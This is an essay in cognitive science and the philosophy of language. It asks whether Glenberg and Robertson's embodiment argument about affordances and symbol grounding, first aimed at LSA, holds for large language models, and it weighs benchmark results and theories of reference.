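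Glenberg and Robertson point out that their students, like LSA, had never come across a sweater stuffed with leaves, yet still saw that it would do for a pillow. People understand sentences unlike those they have learned from, so a theory of language has to deal with such sentences too. This answers the complaint that LSA's training texts didn't describe these particular uses. But Burgess's complaint was broader. The students had spent some twenty years handling paper and clothing, while LSA had a collection of 37,651 short texts. Far more text might have made up the difference, so Glenberg and Robertson offered a further argument to rule that out.

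### Four routes to a sensible combination

Suppose a system contains the symbols 10011001 and 10011010, and someone asks whether the first can stand in the relation 11110001 to the second. In words, the question might be whether a newspaper can cover a face. The system has no stored answer because the combination is new. Glenberg and Robertson consider four ways the system might work out an answer, and reject them all.

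Putting the symbols side by side, as people seem to put shapes together in imagination, produces only a longer string of digits. Adding detailed codes for the shape of a newspaper doesn't help, they say, because those codes have only an arbitrary relation to real shapes. They are right about juxtaposition, but a computer can do other things with a code. If the system stores the widths of a newspaper, a matchbook and a face as binary numbers, it can subtract the face's width from the other two and find that the newspaper is wide enough to cover the face and the matchbook isn't, even though the digits don't look like widths.

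The system might instead use its codes to generate a detailed image, and then inspect the image for fit. Glenberg and Robertson answer that the system would then be relying on the image rather than the codes. They add that if a function can turn the code into an image, that function relates the code to perception, so the code was never arbitrary. The same would presumably apply to the stored widths. This reply protects the argument but seriously weakens it in another way, because whether a symbol is arbitrary now depends on whether some function leads from the symbol to the properties of the thing, regardless of what the symbol looks like or whether the system has a body. To exclude a lookup table, the test would also have to require that the function work for new things. A system trained on text might pass that test.

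Third, the system might reason from stored facts. With thousands of facts about each object, the number of possible chains soon becomes unmanageable. Worse, too many of the chains succeed. A matchbook is made of cardboard, a recycling plant can turn cardboard into a large sheet of newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face, so Mike can use a matchbook to cover his face. The example shows that being able to connect two objects isn't enough. But the chain fails because of other facts, which a system could also reason from: Mike has no recycling plant, he is cold now, and the result would no longer be a matchbook. People also accept an odd use when the story explains it. In another scenario, Erik absurdly dries his feet with his glasses, and Glenberg and Robertson observe that this becomes sensible if he was clowning about in a huge pair carved out of sponge.

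Lastly, the system might weigh many statistical constraints at once and settle on the combination that best satisfies them. Glenberg and Robertson object that there is no way to tell whether a poor fit means nonsense, and that the constraints may not suit the occasion. Breaking a pencil ruins it, and ramming half a pencil through a tennis ball ruins the ball, yet doing both makes a usable spinner for a board game. The example shows well why fixed constraints won't do, but it gives no reason to think that only a grounded system could have constraints that change with the goal. As for the first objection, the students themselves gave judgements on a scale from 1 to 7, so a model that produced degrees of fit would be giving the right kind of answer.

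Even if all four rejections were sound, the conclusion would not follow without some reason to think there is no fifth route. Glenberg and Robertson fall back here on Searle's Chinese room argument that manipulating abstract symbols only ever produces more abstract symbols. That argument concerns whether the symbols mean anything to the system, while the four routes concern whether the system can tell a sensible combination from a silly one. A system might be able to tell them apart even if the symbols mean nothing to it, just as the man in Searle's room gives good answers without understanding Chinese.

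### Whether learned vectors are arbitrary

The argument depends mostly on the claim that symbols are arbitrary. For Harnad, a symbol system manipulates its tokens only by their shapes, which are arbitrary. If everyone swapped the words "rabbit" and "teapot", English would work as well as before.

LSA starts from arbitrary words, but its vectors behave differently. Exchanging the spellings of "rabbit" and "teapot" throughout the texts would leave the two vectors where they were, with new labels. Exchanging the vectors while leaving the texts alone would wreck the model, because "rabbit" would now be far from "hare" and close to "kettle". The individual numbers in a vector are still arbitrary in one respect. For any rotation $Q$ of the whole space,

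$$\frac{(Qu)\cdot(Qv)}{\lVert Qu\rVert\,\lVert Qv\rVert} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so every number could change while every cosine stayed the same. What the texts determine is the pattern of distances. Where people write about similar things in similar ways, that pattern partly follows the things.

Putnam's result still applies to that pattern, so the distances alone can't establish that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that reference comes instead from a representation's history. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries, and learning or evolution must have selected the state because that information helped. Text can supply the chain, since the people who write it live in the world. On this view, a body is neither necessary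 nor sufficient for reference. LSA probably meets the first condition but not the second, because its calculation compresses a table of word counts and nothing corrects it when the result misrepresents the world.

However, the question of reference may not matter for telling newspapers from matchbooks, as long as the distances between word vectors reflect the relevant properties. Distances in LSA mostly reflect topic, and a newspaper and a matchbook are equally far from the topic of faces. Distances that also reflected size and flexibility would put the newspaper closer to a scarf than the matchbook is. The four-route argument doesn't show that such distances can't be learned. By Glenberg and Robertson's own second route, vectors would not be arbitrary if a function could recover an object's size and flexibility from them.

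### Pictures, television and lists of features

Landauer and Dumais had suggested adding pictures to LSA's table to supply what it lacked, and Burgess and Lund had a similar hope for HAL. Glenberg and Robertson compare an LSA extended this way to a child whose only contact with language is television, since both get a stream of words alongside a stream of images. They cite evidence from Steven Pinker and Susan Ervin-Tripp that children can't learn a language that way.

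This is an awkward example for an embodied theory, because the child watching television has a body. She sits on chairs, picks up cups and, by Glenberg's account, already has all the affordances she needs. If she still doesn't learn the language, she is more likely missing somebody who talks with her about what she is looking at and doing. The example shows that words and images presented together are not enough for a human child, but not that a program given both would still confuse the uses of a newspaper with those of a matchbook.

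In 2012 the psychologists Brendan Johns and Michael Jones tried something close to the extension that Landauer and Dumais had in mind, using descriptions instead of pictures. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two psychologists combined word statistics with perceptual norms, which are records of the features people give when asked what things are like. They then ran the model on Glenberg and Robertson's sentences. The similarity between the verb and the object was highest in the related versions, lower in the afforded ones and lowest in the nonafforded ones, the same order as in the human ratings.

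Jones and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that the information LSA lacked could have been perceptual. This supports Glenberg, but the result also creates a problem for the argument from arbitrary symbols. The model had no body and had never perceived anything; it had only other people's reports, coded as data. If such reports count as grounding, then a system can be grounded second-hand, and ordinary text is full of reports about what things are like. If they don't count, then an ungrounded system has distinguished afforded sentences from nonafforded ones, which Glenberg and Robertson said was impossible in principle. Although reproducing the order of three averages is a modest success and, as Jones and colleagues note, doesn't show that people do it the same way, one exception is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

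Burgess later complained, in *High-Dimensional Memory Models*, that critics from the embodied camp kept concluding from particular experimental results that such models are "vacuous in principle". He thought the models were a first approximation to an embodied one. Glenberg did call them "vacuous" in *An Embodied Account of Language Comprehension and Why You Should Care*, but he based that charge on Searle's Chinese room and cited the experiments separately to show that the idea behind them is also wrong. Showing that a theory is vacuous takes different evidence from showing that it is wrong. The experiments show that LSA's cosines fail as a measure of whether a sentence makes sense. Glenberg and Robertson also claim that every theory built on ungrounded symbols must fail in the same way, however much it is refined, whereas embodied theories may be wrong but are "not doomed in principle".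 If so, any system that learns from text alone should fail too. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 the sentences about Mike's newspaper and matchbook, and it did tell such cases apart, though less sharply than people do. Glenberg could reply that GPT-3's symbols still refer to nothing, but then neither GPT-3's results on the sentences nor LSA's would be evidence either way.

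## Whether the argument holds for large language models

Glenberg argues that a system trained on text cannot tell which actions are possible, that its judgements don't match people's, and that it doesn't understand a sentence even when it answers correctly. There was little need to separate these claims for LSA, because it scored the newspaper and the matchbook alike. Later models can often tell such objects apart, so each claim now needs its own evidence.

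### GPT-3 and Erik's wet feet

In 2022, Jones and colleagues reran the 18 scenarios from the first experiment with three neural language models. BERT and RoBERTa predict missing words from the text on both sides, while GPT-3 predicts each word from the text before it. GPT-3 was the largest, with 175 billion parameters compared with 340 million for each of the others. There was reason to expect all three to fail, because people seldom write down what everyone can see, and probably nobody had written that a warm thermos will press the wrinkles out of a skirt.

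In one scenario, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. Jones and colleagues measured the surprisal of the object,

$$-\log_2 p(\text{word}),$$

which is 3 for a word with a probability of one in eight and 10 for one with a probability of about one in a thousand. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for objects like the glasses than for objects like the shirt (p = .003), after allowing for how common the words are. No measure from BERT or RoBERTa showed this difference. Two of them did separate the towel from the shirt, which GPT-3's surprisal did not. GPT-3 was therefore doing something other than tracking which objects usually go with drying.

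Jones and colleagues then had 123 students rate the sentences, with each student seeing only one version of a scenario. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in the ratings for afforded and nonafforded sentences. The label "afforded" or "nonafforded" explained 34%, and adding it improved the predictions from every model measure. Jones and colleagues concluded that people use something beyond word statistics.

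The comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Glenberg and Robertson had assigned the labels using their own sense of what would work, which made the labels more likely to match other people's judgments. Surprisal also measures how likely a word is to come next, not whether the action would succeed. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language model predictions "do not reliably differentiate impossible from improbable events".

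Even if GPT-3 did lack something that people have, the missing thing was not necessarily a body. Jones and colleagues wrote that their results were equally consistent with GPT-3 lacking innate concepts, an ability to deliberate, or a workspace for intermediate results. The last two possibilities became easier to investigate once models could write out their reasoning before answering.

### Paper maps and sandwich wrappers

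Glenberg and Cameron Jones presented the argument to general readers in The Conversation in April 2023. They had asked GPT-3 whether a paper map or a stone would be better for fanning barbecue coals, and it chose the stone. It also chose a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. They explained that a system without hands can't determine what folds or fans, and that it can only "fake" affordances if its training text contained something similar.

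GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggested that it might have learned from earlier inputs, or benefited from its greater size or from training on images. They couldn't repeat the surprisal analysis because GPT-4's word probabilities weren't available. Instead, they asked GPT-4 whether a cup or a lightbulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off, and it chose the cup. The bulb is the better choice if its "bottom" is the screw cap, since the remaining glass can be turned over and filled.

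Trying new examples is a sensible way to check for memorised answers. But one failure is little evidence of how often GPT-4 fails, and if every success only prompts a search for another failure, no success can count in a model's favour. The article also ends by warning readers not to think that ChatGPT understands its words at all, which doesn't follow from its argument that a model without a humanlike body and life won't understand language the way humans do.

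Glenberg doesn't seem to have developed the argument since. He directs Arizona State University's *Laboratory for Embodied Cognition*, whose page lists recent publications up to 2024. Many of them are on children's reading, and none of the titles is about language models. The word "fake" implies that models should do badly with uses they are unlikely to have read about, and other researchers have tested this.

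### Hammering with a saucepan

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing and the objects most associated with it don't work. For example, the best choice for hammering a nail without a hammer is a saucepan, not a screwdriver or a saw. In their first experiment, 100 people chose correctly about 86% of the time. GPT-4o scored about 12 percentage points lower than people when it had to name an object immediately, but it scored 85% when the prompt told it to evaluate each object before choosing.

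In the second experiment, with 296 people, the models could give explanations even without that instruction. The experiment also included harder versions with nine objects and versions that showed the four objects as pictures.

| | Four objects | Four objects, step by step | Nine objects | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | – | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
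| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 81.0% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.0% | 32.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 52.3% | 35.3% | – |

When asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap because it is "designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". GPT-4o chose the cap every time, on the grounds that a waterproof cap will hold water if turned upside down. GPT-3.5 already had the important fact, that the cap keeps water out, but couldn't put it to a new use, so a larger store of remembered facts doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's success. Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may not have been new to the models, and that correct answers don't show how a model reached them.

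Only one of the twenty problems supports Glenberg. Asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did very poorly, usually choosing a peeler, with the explanation that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues plausibly suggest that it may be hard to learn how a thin, hard edge goes through soft food without handling such things.

Choosing from a short list is also easier than inventing a solution. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the GPT-5 family, on tasks that require a model to identify the useful part of an object and explain why it works. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The models often found a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to get the part or property right. Writing out the reasoning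 helped little. In a pilot study on 100 problems from an older benchmark, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's average feasibility score only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5. A language model helped produce *CreativityBench*'s answer key, so some reasonable answers may be missing from it and counted as errors. Even so, the results suggest that a model can pick the right tool with a poor grasp of how it works.

### Guessing what a hidden object can do

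A model given the word "knife" may simply repeat the learned fact that knives cut. To prevent this, *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides the object's identity. The player sees eight possible actions, such as "pierce through", and asks up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before deciding which action it affords. Five people won an average of 64.2% of their games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models, won 45.9%, and GPT-5 won 35.5%. When Jiang and colleagues gave models the object's name and a multiple-choice question, scores rose to between 54.6% and 75.6%.

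Jiang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models rely on remembered uses. But the game also tests skill at asking questions, and after about the fifth question the models' questions hardly narrowed the options. A simple program that chose its questions to narrow the options as much as possible, using ten example objects for each action, won 51.2% of its games. The program had no body either, so doing that well doesn't require one.

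The games that the models won are stronger evidence against the claim that they only fake affordances. Guessing would win one game in eight. Jiang and colleagues showed four models the transcripts of games they had won and asked them to name the object. GPT-5 named it correctly 9.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5%. The models had usually worked out a possible action from the object's material and shape without knowing what the object was. They may have relied on general facts from text, such as that sharp metal things pierce, but people do the same with objects they have only read about.

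These scores come from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025, so current models may score higher. The scores are still enough to reject the claim that models without bodies cannot tell which actions are possible. Most of the strong results come from models that also trained on images, so those results don't show how far text alone can go. But GPT-3 trained only on text, and its surprisal already distinguished Erik's shirt from his glasses.

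### Matching human judgements

The claim that models don't match people's judgements has more support, particularly for movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some questions were about emotion or size, and others were about how much a person experiences something, such as a flower, by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

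Xu and colleagues tested whether models agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for emotion, size and similar qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. The six for the senses and movement all involved GPT-4. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the qualities that people associate with vision. This would be expected if training on images helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

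Glenberg would predict the gap for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe movements in text, or that knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. Only the second explanation supports Glenberg's argument, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two. The ratings also measure something other than knowledge of affordances. A model has no torso, so it has to estimate what people would report about theirs. It could do this badly and still describe accurately what someone can do with a flower.

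Scoring below humans doesn't show a lack of understanding either. Gjerde and colleagues make this point about an earlier study by Eunice Yiu and others, which asked, for example, how to draw a circle without a compass, where the answer was to use a round-bottomed teapot. GPT-4 scored 75.9%, children 85.2% and adults 95.7%. The gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children, but nobody concluded that children don't understand what teapots are like.

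### Whether correct answers show understanding

Harnad thinks that no conversation could show that a model understands. In a dialogue with GPT-4 published in *Language writ large* (2025), he argues that GPT-4's words are not grounded even indirectly, because definitions help only a learner who has already grounded some words by sensing things and acting on them. GPT-4 can still explain a word to a human reader, as a dictionary can, because the reader supplies the grounding. He says that a dictionary's words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote it, and that GPT-4's words are parasitic in the same way.

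Unlike Glenberg and Jones, Harnad doesn't rely on the model's mistakes. He says its abilities astonish him and nobody yet understands them, and he suggests that patterns in language at an enormous scale may partly explain them. His standard for grounding is a robot that can talk about the world and act in it indistinguishably from a person. Meeting that standard wouldn't show whether the robot felt anything, and he holds that understanding a sentence feels like something.

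This position is more consistent than the one in The Conversation, but it fits less easily with models that also take in images. In 1990, Harnad proposed grounding basic names in the ability to recognise things by sight. GPT-4o solved 83% of Gjerde and colleagues' problems when it was given the objects only as pictures, so it must have recognised most of the objects. By Harnad's 1990 standard, that looks like a start on grounding. Harnad could reply that recognising a photograph is much less than what his robot would have to do.

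The defence of language models starts from the fact that people wrote the text they learn from. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that vocabularies contain distinctions that few individuals could have worked out alone. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them readily, and people without them struggle to represent exact quantities even if they live in a society that counts. To predict the next word in everything from recipes to scientific findings, a powerful enough learner has to pick up much of the structure of the world that people are writing about. Lupyan et al. call the result "a compressed model of the world" and say it includes perceptual and causal relations that many had thought impossible to learn by observation alone.

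On this view, a model's dependence on other people's experience is no objection, because much of what any person knows depends on it too. Harnad would answer that people can connect what they read to things they have encountered themselves. Lupyan et al. explain how a model could learn what newspapers are like, but not what makes its word "newspaper" refer to newspapers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference could explain this. When people grade a language model's answers for accuracy and further training makes the highly graded ones more likely, some of the model's internal states may persist because the information they carry is true. If so, those states have the history of correction that LSA lacked, even though the model has no body.

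A defender of Glenberg could cite evidence about people. Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2026), in *Action and abstraction*, report that interfering with the motor system changes meaning when people understand language. Jones and colleagues had called for experiments of this general kind because they test whether people use their bodies to understand. But a theory of how people understand language can't by itself show that there is no other way to understand it, and people may not all do it the same way. When Gjerde and colleagues asked their participants how they had solved the problems, 65% said they had visualised the objects, 23% that they had reasoned about properties, and 12% that they had used intuition. Such reports are a poor guide to what goes on in the mind, but they don't support the idea that everyone has to imagine performing the action.

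Trott, who worked on the 2022 study, puts the inference more carefully in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, writing that if humanlike understanding depends on embodiment, most language models can't understand language, "at least in the same way that humans do". That qualification leaves room for another kind of understanding. To rule it out, Glenberg would need an argument that covers every possible system. The four-route argument was meant to do this but failed. A model's success also doesn't show that people understand language without relying on their bodies. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, warn that many popular language models are implausible as models of the mind.

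Whether the claim that models don't understand can be tested depends on what it means. If understanding means understanding through a body, no answer from a bodiless model could be evidence for or against the claim. If the claim is that models only repeat uses they have read about, it can be tested, and the results of the games with hidden objects are already evidence against it.

Looking inside a model would be a stronger test. Gjerde and colleagues cite research that has located a model's internal representations of particular concepts and changed its output by altering them. Someone could look for the representation of flexibility and alter it so that the model treats Mike's newspaper as stiff. If the model then stopped recommending the newspaper as a scarf but still described it as something to read, its original answer must have depended on the property rather than on a remembered phrase.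 This would largely answer the charge that the model is faking, though it wouldn't persuade Harnad, who asks what the representation refers to and whether anyone feels the understanding.

Robots would test Glenberg's view more directly. Some language models interact with physical environments or generate plans for robots, and he and Jones described this work as crucial steps towards embodied understanding. If a model trained only on text gained control of a robot arm, practised with ordinary objects, and then gave much better advice about unfamiliar ones, that would be good evidence that it had learned something from handling objects that it had not learned from text. If its movements improved but its advice stayed the same, it would have learned how to carry out actions it could already identify as possible.
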